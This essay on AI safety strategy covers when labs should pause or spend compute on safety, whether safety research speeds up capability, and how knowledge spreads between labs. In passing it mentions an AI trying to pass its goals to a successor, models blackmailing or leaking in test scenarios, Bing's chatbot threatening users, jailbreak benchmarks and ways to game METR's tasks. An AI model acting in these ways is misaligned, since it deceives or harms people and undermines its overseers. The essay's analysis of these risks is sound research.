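The AI Futures Project and Gan also picture a pause differently. In Gan's model, the lab keeps running its newest AI, which is itself dangerous. Late in the takeoff, this danger outweighs the benefit of waiting, so pausing raises the overall risk from about month 16 onwards if safety research keeps its usual share of compute. But if a lab caught an AI trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, the AI Futures Project would want that AI withdrawn until the lab had good safeguards. Withdrawing it would make waiting less dangerous, which strengthens the case for a late delay.

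The AI Futures Project also sees practical reasons to begin early. A government that plans to wait for the Automated Coder might change its mind, or might recognise the milestone only after AI had gone well beyond it. Starting early would also give regulators practice. The group's members disagree about whether aggressive pacing today would be clearly good or roughly neutral, partly because they expect the Automated Coder at different times.

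### When should a lab spend most on safety?

A lab can give safety research more compute without slowing capability research, so the best time to do this doesn't have to be the best time for a delay. In his paper on compute allocation, Gan finds that the extra safety compute should come early. If safety research gets 26 percent of compute for roughly the first 12 months of the takeoff, with the increase taken entirely from compute that serves customers, and then goes back to 5 percent, the probability of catastrophe is 52 percent. It is 58 percent if safety gets a constant 15 percent. Customers lose the same total amount of service in both cases, and no capability arrives late.

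Using safety compute early works better partly because knowledge gained early protects everything after it. Customers also lose less when a percentage point of the lab's compute goes to safety at the start of the takeoff, because it then represents fewer chips running weaker models.

This result depends on how safety research uses compute. Gan assumes that a given share of the lab's compute produces the same amount of safety knowledge each month, even though the lab has eight times as many chips at the end of the takeoff as at the start. If safety progress grew with the square root of the number of chips instead, the growth in compute would no longer favour early spending, but the other reasons to spend early would remain.

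Better AI could also make later safety research more productive, which is one reason the AI Futures Project wants a late delay. In Gan's baseline, a lab should shift its spending towards the end of the takeoff only if this productivity more than triples during the takeoff.

A lab could therefore follow both pieces of advice by moving compute from customers to safety early in the takeoff, while its capabilities stay on schedule, and then slowing capability research near the end. Gan would still expect an earlier slowdown to reduce risk more in most of the cases he tests.

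### How the need for safety work changes

The effort a lab must make to keep its AI safe is sometimes called the safety tax. One argument is that this tax will rise as AI gets stronger and later fall. AI that is only about as capable as people has few ways to cause an existential catastrophe, because it would struggle to gain power or run a large research project in secret. By the time AI is far more capable than people, researchers may have a mature theory of how to build safe systems, and AI can do much of the work. The tax would therefore be highest in between, when AI is somewhat smarter than people but safety methods are still immature.

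Automation could make this middle period worse. If AI automates capability research before safety research, the lab needs to give safety a larger share of its compute for safety research to keep up. In the reverse order, a smaller share could be enough. This favours spending early on tools that automate safety research, so that they are ready when the tax is highest.

The peak would probably come after Gan's model ends. His takeoff period ends when AI dominates top human experts, and in the baseline the danger ends then too. When he lets the danger continue past that point, the choice between customers and capability research barely changes, and the case for early safety spending weakens but still holds. A late delay becomes more attractive, because what the lab learns just before the endpoint also reduces the danger afterward.

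## Can safety research itself advance capability?

Safety research can advance capability, and in one case it helped create a product that changed the whole industry. There are three main ways this can happen:

- **A safety method can make models more useful.** Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want, and also makes it better at its job.
- **Understanding how models work can suggest better designs.** If researchers discover how a model uses information from earlier in a text, engineers can check whether a new design does it as well.
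- **A safety fix can remove an obstacle to release.** If a lab won't release a model that leaks customers' data, whoever stops the leaks brings the release forward, even though the model is no smarter than before.

A better design raises capability directly, while a model that is more useful or easier to release raises it mainly by earning money for chips and helping the lab's own researchers.

### How human-feedback training began

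Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer, came out of alignment research. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano says he began writing about it in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge a model's actions and train it to act in ways they rated highly. Most researchers he spoke to considered this impractical because human judgments are expensive.

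He wanted to show that the method could work so that researchers could move on to harder problems, such as how people can judge work they don't fully understand. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* quotes him calling the method a "basic solution".

Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017 and considered using computer-generated feedback for the first test. Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that human feedback would be more convincing. In one of the resulting experiments, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments, without a written definition of a backflip.

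Applying the method to language models took longer. Christiano built a prototype in 2017 with Alec Radford's help, but it wasn't promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, and it finished its first language project in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and the team improved the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Some of the team then began that work, which Ryan Lowe eventually led. An alignment project had turned into product development, though no one had decided to move resources from safety to capability.

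### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

Lowe's group published its results in early 2022 and called its models InstructGPT. The group started from GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). Contractors wrote example answers and ranked models' answers, and OpenAI used both to train models of several sizes. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3.

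The small model didn't know more than GPT-3 or reason better, but it was more likely to answer a question instead of following it with more questions. Training on human feedback also lowered models' scores on some standard tests, and OpenAI limited the loss by mixing in some of the original kind of training. InstructGPT was therefore a safety method that slightly reduced capability as measured by test scores, though customers strongly preferred the result.

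OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It combined a stronger underlying model with human-feedback training and a free web page where anyone could use it. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application until then. Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI that month, reportedly worth $10 billion. In February, Google announced its chatbot, Bard, and Microsoft added one to Bing, its search engine.

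Human feedback wasn't the only reason for ChatGPT's success. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that outside developers had been able to use the underlying model for about ten months before ChatGPT, and that OpenAI had urged them to build a chat product (*Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, LessWrong). That suggests the free and simple interface mattered a lot. But a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, pointed out that OpenAI had long banned most interesting uses of chatbots, which may be why nobody built one.

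In the same discussion, Christiano says Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before ChatGPT and used it for research without attracting much attention. If so, the investment boom depended on OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT as well as on the research behind it.

### How much sooner did human feedback bring AGI?

In January 2023, Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on human feedback and early language models, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He called these figures wild guesses, though they are consistent with each other, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

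Christiano expected a small effect mainly because he thought others would soon have done the same work. Labs also had cruder alternatives, such as training a model on examples of good conversations, and he thought a chatbot trained that way would have had a similar reception. He cited comparisons of two OpenAI models, one trained on good examples and the other on human feedback, which found only modest differences.

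Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He compared ChatGPT's effect to $10 billion of extra investment in capability research and attributed at least half of that effect to human feedback.

In February 2023, Bing's chatbot insulted and threatened some of its users, and one commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback. Habryka concluded that the alternatives to human feedback couldn't produce a viable product. Others replied that Microsoft had probably trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that other models without human feedback didn't. The case is weak evidence because it relies on a guess about Microsoft's methods. Still, it shows why comparing typical answers may understate the value of human feedback, because a large company also worries about a chatbot's worst answers.

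Habryka and Christiano then tried to work out how much they disagreed. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2 to 5 percent of it. Christiano guessed that an increase of this size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks in total.

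Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted was three to five times as effective at bringing AGI closer as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly to AGI. He also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies.

In a rough calculation where progress responds to investment as it responds to compute in Gan's model, with an elasticity of 1/2, 5 percent more investment for one year speeds up progress by about 2.5 percent and brings AGI forward by just over a week. If the extra money is five times as effective, it counts as 25 percent more investment and brings AGI forward by about six weeks. To reach the higher estimate of 8 to 16 weeks, the extra investment has to last longer than a year, or competition has to change how labs use the money they already have.

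Habryka's and Christiano's estimates are both guesses. Even Habryka's is only a few months, for what may be the largest spillover from safety research so far.

The early start may also have helped safety less than Christiano had hoped. He expected human feedback to lead to methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a person judge. He thought such methods would start giving interesting results with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but his estimate was off by a factor of about 100. He considers this a fairly good argument that researchers could have worked on something else while others developed human feedback.

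### Do safety benchmarks measure capability?

Human feedback is only one method. *Safetywashing* examined more broadly whether safety and capability scores rise together, in three steps:

1. The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They combined the 12 scores into one capability score, using the weighted sum that best separates the models from each other. This single number captured about 71 percent of the variation in the results.
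3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −100 percent means the reverse order.

The capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5 percent on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly measures little that they don't. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

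| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives good answers in conversation | 79% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists prompts written to get around its safeguards | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves ethically in text-based games | −50% |
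| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study largely tracked capability, meaning that scores on them generally rose as models got stronger. This correlation doesn't show whether safety research improves capability, since a method could raise a model's TruthfulQA score without helping it with mathematics.

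Safety benchmarks may contribute to spillover indirectly. If a lab judges its safety team by a score that also rises with capability, the team's easiest way to succeed may be to make the model more capable. The lab would then be paying for capability research out of its safety budget. A benchmark on which more capable models do no better, or do worse, doesn't create this incentive.

Measures of the same property can differ widely in how strongly they correlate with capability. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of two common measures of calibration, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5 percent with language models' accuracy, and root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of 20.1 percent. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so a model can improve its score just by answering more questions correctly.

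Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar contrast in tests for AI agents. They ran four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Models' headline scores on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on a broad knowledge test, but the share of harmless records they correctly labelled safe had a correlation of only 0.16 with those scores.

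That second correlation had been 0.85 for the first nine models tested, which is a good reason to distrust results from only a few models. The headline score is also a poor measure of safety, because a program that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

Models' behavior seems less closely tied to their capability than their knowledge is. When Wang and colleagues tested whether models would blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios, models with more knowledge tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44, which weakened to −0.16 when more models were added. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports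 preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that stronger models are easier to attack or misbehave more.

So there seems to be plenty of room for safety work that doesn't raise capability, but it can be hard to tell whether a particular method does. Of the 40 agent benchmarks in the *Taxonomy* review, 24 measure only safety, so a team that relies on one of them won't see whether its method also made the agent better at ordinary tasks.

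### Has interpretability produced better models?

Researchers have improved models by looking inside them since at least 2013, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus built a tool to show which patterns activated each layer of a leading image classifier. Zeiler and Fergus saw that the first layer was missing some kinds of detail, so they changed the size and spacing of its filters, and the new network made fewer mistakes. Their work used the kind of understanding that interpretability researchers now seek, though it wasn't safety research.

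A later case did start in a safety team. In 2022 Anthropic's interpretability researchers described induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what came after it. A group mostly at Stanford used this behaviour as a quick test for alternatives to the transformer. Existing alternatives did badly, so the group designed H3, which did well. A small model that combined H3 with parts of a transformer predicted text better than an ordinary transformer. One participant in the LessWrong discussion cited H3 as a sign that interpretability could help people invent better architectures.

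Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, replied that he couldn't name a leading model whose gains in accuracy had come from interpretability research. H3 doesn't contradict this, since it was a small research model. But labs keep many details of their best models secret, so outsiders might never hear of a counterexample.

### When a safety problem holds back a release

Hendrycks and Christiano disagreed partly because they meant different things by capability. Hendrycks meant general abilities such as reasoning, planning and prediction. He divided truthfulness into accuracy, which he considered a capability, and calibration and honesty, which he considered safety properties. By his definition, getting a model to report what it believes, without teaching it new facts, is safety work.

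Christiano replied that confident false statements were a major obstacle to using AI in products, especially for a company like Google. Removing that obstacle could bring in a lot of money even if the model learned nothing new, and that money could buy chips for capability research. Hendrycks accepts that safety can hasten danger in this way, but thinks the effect is very small compared with that of working on capability directly.

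A safety fix can increase the overall risk. Suppose a lab will release a model only if it estimates the risk of catastrophe to be below 1 percent, and safety research lowers its estimate from 3 percent to 0.9 percent. The lab releases the model, and the world faces a 0.9 percent risk that it would otherwise have avoided, unless someone else would have released something similar. This is a serious possibility because most of the harm would fall on people outside the lab, so the lab may accept more risk than is good for society.

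By 2026 safety work had become a condition for training as well as release, as in OpenAI's September pause. During such a pause, moving people from capability to safety can bring AGI closer. Suppose 20 researchers need ten weeks to build the safeguards, and adding 20 more from capability teams, who can't train their models in the meantime, shortens this to six. The lab resumes training four weeks earlier than it would have without the transfer, but it is still six weeks behind where it would be if it had never paused.

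### How much do safety researchers add to capability progress?

In *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, Christiano roughly estimates that if 10 percent of researchers work on safety without worrying about capability spillover, they will speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent. He thinks 10 percent more capability researchers would add only about 3 percent, because researchers duplicate each other's work and compute matters too. The formula for labour and compute also gives 3 percent when staff have a weight of one third.

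If both numbers are right, a safety researcher contributes at most about a third as much to capability as a capability researcher does. A lab that moves someone from capability to safety would therefore lose at least about two thirds of that person's contribution to capability. If progress were 1 percent faster for ten years, AGI would arrive about five weeks earlier.

Another participant objected that some of the most valuable ideas come from safety researchers, who are unusually likely to imagine AGI in detail and to look for designs beyond making models larger. Human feedback is the obvious example. If a few ideas cause most of the spillover, the average effect per project can be misleading. Suppose 99 out of 100 safety projects do nothing for capability and one brings AGI forward by a year. The average is less than four days per project, although no project has an effect of that size.

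Christiano answered that clever ideas mostly don't matter much, because the field has consistently overrated them compared with spending money on larger models. He thinks people who care about safety sped up AI mainly by correcting this mistake, above all when OpenAI trained GPT-3. But they did that deliberately, as capability research, so it shouldn't count as spillover from safety work, and a lab wouldn't cause it by moving more people into alignment.

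The two sides also disagree about how much spillover to accept. Christiano would score a project by its contribution to safety minus *X* times its effect on capability. A project with one unit of safety and no capability then scores 1, while a project with ten units of safety and one of capability scores 10 − *X*, which is better if *X* is less than 9. Hendrycks agrees that what ultimately matters is the balance between safety and capability, but he worries that researchers will misjudge it in favour of work they already want to do. He would rather they aim to avoid capability gains altogether.

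The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that advances in safety and alignment almost always bring AGI closer. Once a lab finds a way to get an AI to do what people want, it quickly uses that method to release products and build tools for its own developers. An obedient coding assistant can help build the next model, and interpretability tools help developers understand what they are building. This claim concerns the direction of the effect, not its size, so it is compatible with Christiano's estimate of less than 1 percent.

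"Almost always" seems too strong for safety research as a whole. Several safety methods found by Chen and colleagues' agents made small models worse at following instructions. Making image classifiers more resistant to deliberately misleading pictures tends to reduce their accuracy on ordinary ones. Research that uncovers a dangerous flaw can also lead a lab to pause. Critch's argument is much more convincing for methods that make models do what their users want. He also doesn't think an earlier AGI is always worse, since it could avoid a large compute overhang.

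### Safety work that has to be done in sequence

Even a small spillover could do harm if safety research needs a minimum number of years. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, argues this in *A note about differential technological development*. He rejects the common defence that research is good on balance if it advances alignment more than capability.

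In his example, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research:

- People can do 900 of them in parallel, in pieces of five years each. With 180 people, this part takes five years.
- The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help.

Different people can work on the four long pieces at the same time, so the whole job takes at least 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, researchers who start now can finish a year before it arrives. Now suppose a research programme completes all 900 parallel years, nine tenths of the work, but brings AGI forward by two years. AGI then arrives in year 24, a year before the long pieces can be finished.

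The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on AGI arriving just after the long pieces are finished. Losing two years would do no harm if AGI were 40 years away, and the long pieces would be late anyway if it were 20 years away.

When the date of AGI is uncertain, the two lost years make it less likely, but still possible, that the long pieces are ready in time. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now. The chance that the long pieces are ready is 62.5 percent without the programme and 57.5 percent with it. If the programme also raises the chance that the parallel work is finished from 80 to 90 percent, the overall chance of success rises from 50 to about 52 percent.

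Bringing AGI forward by two years, from year 26 to year 24, would also require a lot of spillover. The programme would have to speed up capability progress by more than 8 percent for the entire period. If all safety research together speeds it up by 1 percent, as in Christiano's upper estimate, AGI arrives about three months early. In Soares's example, the long pieces would still be ready about nine months before AGI.

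Nobody has measured how much alignment work has to happen in sequence. Soares draws on the history of science, where a new generation has often had to grow up with flawed concepts before somebody could replace them. He thinks theoretical work on how minds and goals function is mostly sequential in this way, while many people can study the behaviour of existing models in parallel. The August study of AI agents, which tested hundreds of training methods in half-hour runs, is an extreme case of parallel work. If most of the remaining problems can be worked on in parallel like this, his argument is much weaker.

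The Automated Coder may now be only a few years away. If alignment needs 25 years of human thought, people won't finish in time, with or without spillover, and would need AI to speed up the parts that take longest. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* notes that AI systems can become more intelligent, and better at choosing research, much faster than people can.

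But the same article considers whether AI research itself is hard to divide among many workers. If so, capability progress also depends on steps that must happen in order. Spillover that only adds more capability research would then have little effect on when AGI arrives, but an idea that removed one of those steps could have a large effect.

One reply to *A note about differential technological development* asked Soares for numbers and questioned whether the date of AGI is what matters most. The commenter cared more about the time between people understanding roughly how to build AGI and the arrival of strong superintelligence. They guessed that each doubling of that period could be worth about 0.5 to 1 percent of the value of the future. On this view, research that brought AGI forward by a few weeks could still be worthwhile if it lengthened that period.

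Soares thinks mainstream safety work is more likely than unusual theoretical work to shorten the time to AGI, but usually only by a little, because somebody else would probably have the same idea within months or years. When unusual work does have an effect, it could be large. He therefore wants researchers of both kinds to be careful about what they publish.

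## How does knowledge from one lab reach its rivals, and what does that cost?

A lab's discoveries can reach rivals even if it doesn't publish them. Researchers change jobs, rivals train their models on the answers of stronger ones, thieves copy files, and public benchmarks show everyone which skills to work on. This matters for a lab that wants to slow down, because its lead is smaller when rivals can copy its work quickly. Recent estimates put the best freely downloadable models about four to ten months behind the best closed ones.

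### Papers and products

Google researchers published the transformer architecture in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later. Labs have since become more secretive about capability research, for the reason McCandlish gave when Anthropic redacted the report on its research speed. They have less reason to hide safety results, which make the lab look responsible and seldom help a rival win customers. The leading labs therefore probably publish more safety work than capability work.

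Products carry capability knowledge even if the lab publishes nothing about how it built them. Once a lab releases a model with a new ability, rivals know that the ability is possible and worth pursuing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples:

- OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Several labs followed within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, trained its reasoning model R1 with about a tenth of the compute of o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative.
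- A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. DeepMind had made only limited information public.

A rival that knows a method still has to work out the details and train a model. This might take three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese labs, use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. If they could copy everything they needed, they could skip most of those experiments.

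Leaders copy too. Chinese labs often publish their methods and release their models openly, so American labs can learn from them at little cost.

### Staff who change employers

People take what they know about both safety and capability to their next employer. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. According to Christiano, Anthropic had trained an assistant much like ChatGPT well before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a new company could nearly catch up with its founders' old one in under two years. Jan Leike took his knowledge of alignment from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024.

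A participant in one forum discussion argued that estimates of how much safety researchers speed up AI are far too low if they leave out the founding of labs, since people worried about AI risk helped create both OpenAI and Anthropic. That is a fair point about the field's history, but founding a lab is a deliberate choice, like OpenAI's decision to train GPT-3, so it doesn't count as spillover from safety research.

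Staff moves can help the leading labs as well as those behind. Researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a French company with much less compute, but others move to the labs with the most chips. Epoch reports that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The richest labs may therefore gain more from staff moves than they lose.

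### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A rival sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The answers can show how to approach hard problems, a skill the first lab may have spent months teaching its model through reinforcement learning. Labs routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions.

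In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of distilling Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account over weeks or months, so many of the accounts may not have looked unusual on their own.

OpenAI sent a similar warning to a congressional committee that month. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI described how Chinese companies used third-party services to get around its access restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers also buy logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts.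 A lab can hardly prevent such purchases without restricting ordinary customers. China rejects the accusations.

Results from DeepSeek's own models suggest that distillation works well until the student model becomes too small. R1 scored 71.5 percent on a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's answers scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

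Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation lets a lab reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less. The evidence is patchy because the savings vary enormously between tests. A distilled model may also do well on the skills it copied but worse on everything else. The lab still must do much of its own reinforcement learning, because reasoning across many kinds of task usually takes trial and error as well as good examples.

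People disagree about how much Chinese labs depend on distillation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, calls distillation the core of those labs' strategy and claims that it significantly shortens their development. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that distillation played at most a relatively small part in Kimi K3, the model Moonshot released in July 2026, and credits Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and training environments.

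Neither side has measured the contribution. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the gains "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company can't quantify them precisely. Both sides could be partly right, because a model that is far behind has more to learn from a stronger one than a model that has nearly caught up does.

A lab that sells access to its best model can limit distillation but probably can't stop it. Distillation mostly transfers capability, since Anthropic thinks distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible because the rival chooses the questions. The campaigns Anthropic found concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use, so these exchanges presumably contain few examples of Claude refusing a dangerous request.

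American labs can also learn from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model.

### Theft

A thief who copies a model's weights (its parameters) gets the finished model without having to train it. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online about a week later. The leak came from a large group that Meta had trusted with the weights, so we can't infer from it how hard it would be to steal a closely guarded model.

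Stolen plans and code help a rival more slowly than a stolen model would, because the rival still has to train its own. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with taking confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with two Chinese companies. Files like these could help a company build its own data centres.

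Stealing a model's weights transfers its capabilities more reliably than its safety. The weights include the effects of safety training, but the thief can remove them with further training. The thief also doesn't get the lab's monitoring systems, such as Anthropic's screening of its agents' actions.

### Benchmarks and the dispute over METR

Every lab can learn from a public benchmark which skills people can measure and how far the best models have come. Labs then have a reason to improve those skills, which advances safety if the skill is honesty and capability if it is programming.

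In July 2026 people argued over whether METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, speeds up the field. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's graph of these estimates shows rapid exponential growth.

*Measuring is not enough anymore* argues that METR's graph of AI agents' performance on long tasks has probably increased the risk from AI, partly through its influence on investors. In January 2026, two partners at Sequoia, a large venture capital firm, wrote that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was agents' performance on such tasks, and they cited METR. The post also argues that the public learns little from the graph because most people who would study it already know roughly what AI can do.

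The post also compares the graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore later described his law as partly self-fulfilling, because every chip company invested enough to keep up with it. If AI labs invest to keep up with METR's trend in the same way, the graph helps cause the progress it measures.

The author, who built one of METR's test tasks, is unsure about this conclusion and accepts that governments may use the graph well. The author also praises most of METR's other work, such as its tests of how well people can monitor a model, because those tests give labs a reason to make models easier to monitor.

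One commenter replied that METR published the graph only in March 2025, so it can't have caused the earlier progress it showed. That is right, but the graph could still have affected later progress. The commenter also argued that scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute, hold whatever people believe. This argument is weaker, because those laws don't determine how much compute investors will pay for.

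In another discussion, a METR employee speaking only for themselves argued that labs already believed AI might soon improve itself and were aiming for it, and that the public mainly learned from the graph what the labs thought. If the graph had mostly driven investment, the employee would expect labs to ask METR how to make models better at long tasks, and to publish or leak plans for reaching particular time horizons. Someone who seemed to work at a frontier lab said that labs cared about long tasks for reasons unrelated to METR's benchmark.

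METR's openness could also help labs more directly. *How to game the METR plot* notes that anyone can read descriptions of many of the tasks, and that the tasks that take a person roughly 1.5 to 3.5 hours are mostly cybersecurity exercises and machine-learning engineering. A lab could pay for training data on those skills. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) also announced that METR had released its infrastructure, data and analysis code so that others could check and extend the work, though METR keeps many tasks private.

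Training models for the test would raise their scores more than their general ability. This training would still speed up AI research somewhat if it made the models better at machine-learning engineering.

The graph's effect on investment is probably small. If it raised total AI investment by 1 percent for a year, AGI would arrive about two days sooner, by the rough calculation used earlier for ChatGPT. If that money were five times as effective as other investment, AGI would arrive nine days sooner. The effect could be larger, as the comparison with Moore's law suggests, but only if labs have used the graph to set their targets, and nobody in the dispute offers direct evidence that they have.

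### How far behind are the followers?

Researchers often measure how knowledge spreads between labs by comparing closed models with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Many of the best open models come from Chinese labs. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson estimated for Epoch AI that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on Epoch's Capabilities Index was 8 points. Epoch's earlier estimate was three months and 7 points.

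*How far behind are open models* used 17 separate benchmarks instead of one index. For most of them it set a series of thresholds, five percentage points apart. It noted when a closed model first passed each threshold and counted the months until an open model did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them 4.3 months later. The results depend a good deal on the test:

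| Comparison | Lag of open models |
|---|---|
| Epoch's index, earlier estimate | 3 months |
| Epoch's index, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Epoch's furniture-assembly test | About 7 months |

The furniture test, described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, checks whether a model can follow the assembly of IKEA products in photographs.

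Open models lag further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones, which suggests that their developers train towards the public ones, intentionally or not. If so, the lag on real work could be longer still. But researchers often run open models through outside companies to keep private questions secret, and these companies sometimes run the models badly. Makers of closed models may also have had access to some of the private questions. Both problems would make the lag on private benchmarks look longer than it is.

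Epoch's figures of 8 points and "about four months" don't quite match, because 8 points would take almost seven months at the recent trend of about 14 points a year. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that level in November 2025. "About four months" is therefore best read as the short end of a range.

The lag may also be growing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it has grown slightly since October 2025, and in the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

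But a single release can change how far behind a rival appears to be. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on important benchmarks. Amodei may still have been right, since a model can do well on general benchmarks and still be worse at hacking.

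These lags don't measure how much knowledge passed between labs. Moonshot would have made some of the same discoveries without help, and nobody knows how far behind it would be if it had learned nothing from others. Closed labs also use new models internally before they release them, so their lead is probably longer than release dates suggest.

### Does knowledge transfer make it harder to slow down?

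The argument that transfer has costs runs as follows:

1. When knowledge reaches rivals, the leading lab's lead gets shorter.
2. A lab with a shorter lead has less time to slow down before somebody overtakes it.
3. A lab that can't keep its results to itself has less reason to pay for them.
4. So transfer leaves the leading lab with less room for safety and weaker reasons to invest in it.

Knowledge transfer between labs shortens the lead only if followers gain more from it than the leader does. Published methods and staff who change labs can benefit either side, so their net effect is unclear. Distillation mostly helps followers, because a model usually has more to learn from a stronger model than from a weaker one.

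Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and the leader's compute doubles every six months. The follower's compute is then about 20 months behind the leader's. If distillation makes the follower's compute four times as effective, the gap falls from tenfold to 2.5-fold, and the lag falls to about eight months. This rough illustration leaves out differences in methods, but it shows how distillation could take a year off the lead without closing the compute gap.

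**A lab with a shorter lead has less room to slow down** if its rival carries on at the same speed. Bostrom made this argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought openness about source code and science could tighten competition around the time advanced AI arrives. A lab might then be unable to win if it used any safety method that took time or reduced performance. Anthropic is reportedly unwilling to slow down unless the rest of the industry does too, which suggests that labs worry about this.

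However, a rival that depends on the leader's knowledge also slows down when the leader does. Suppose Lab A is six months ahead of Lab B, which gets half its progress from A's models and methods. If A pauses and B soon runs out of things to copy, B progresses at half speed and needs about 12 months to catch up. Similarly, the AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States but would need about a year to catch up if American labs halted.

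So the measured lead can understate how long the leader could pause. Lab A would still be better off if nothing had leaked, because B would have moved at half speed all along and would be more than six months behind.

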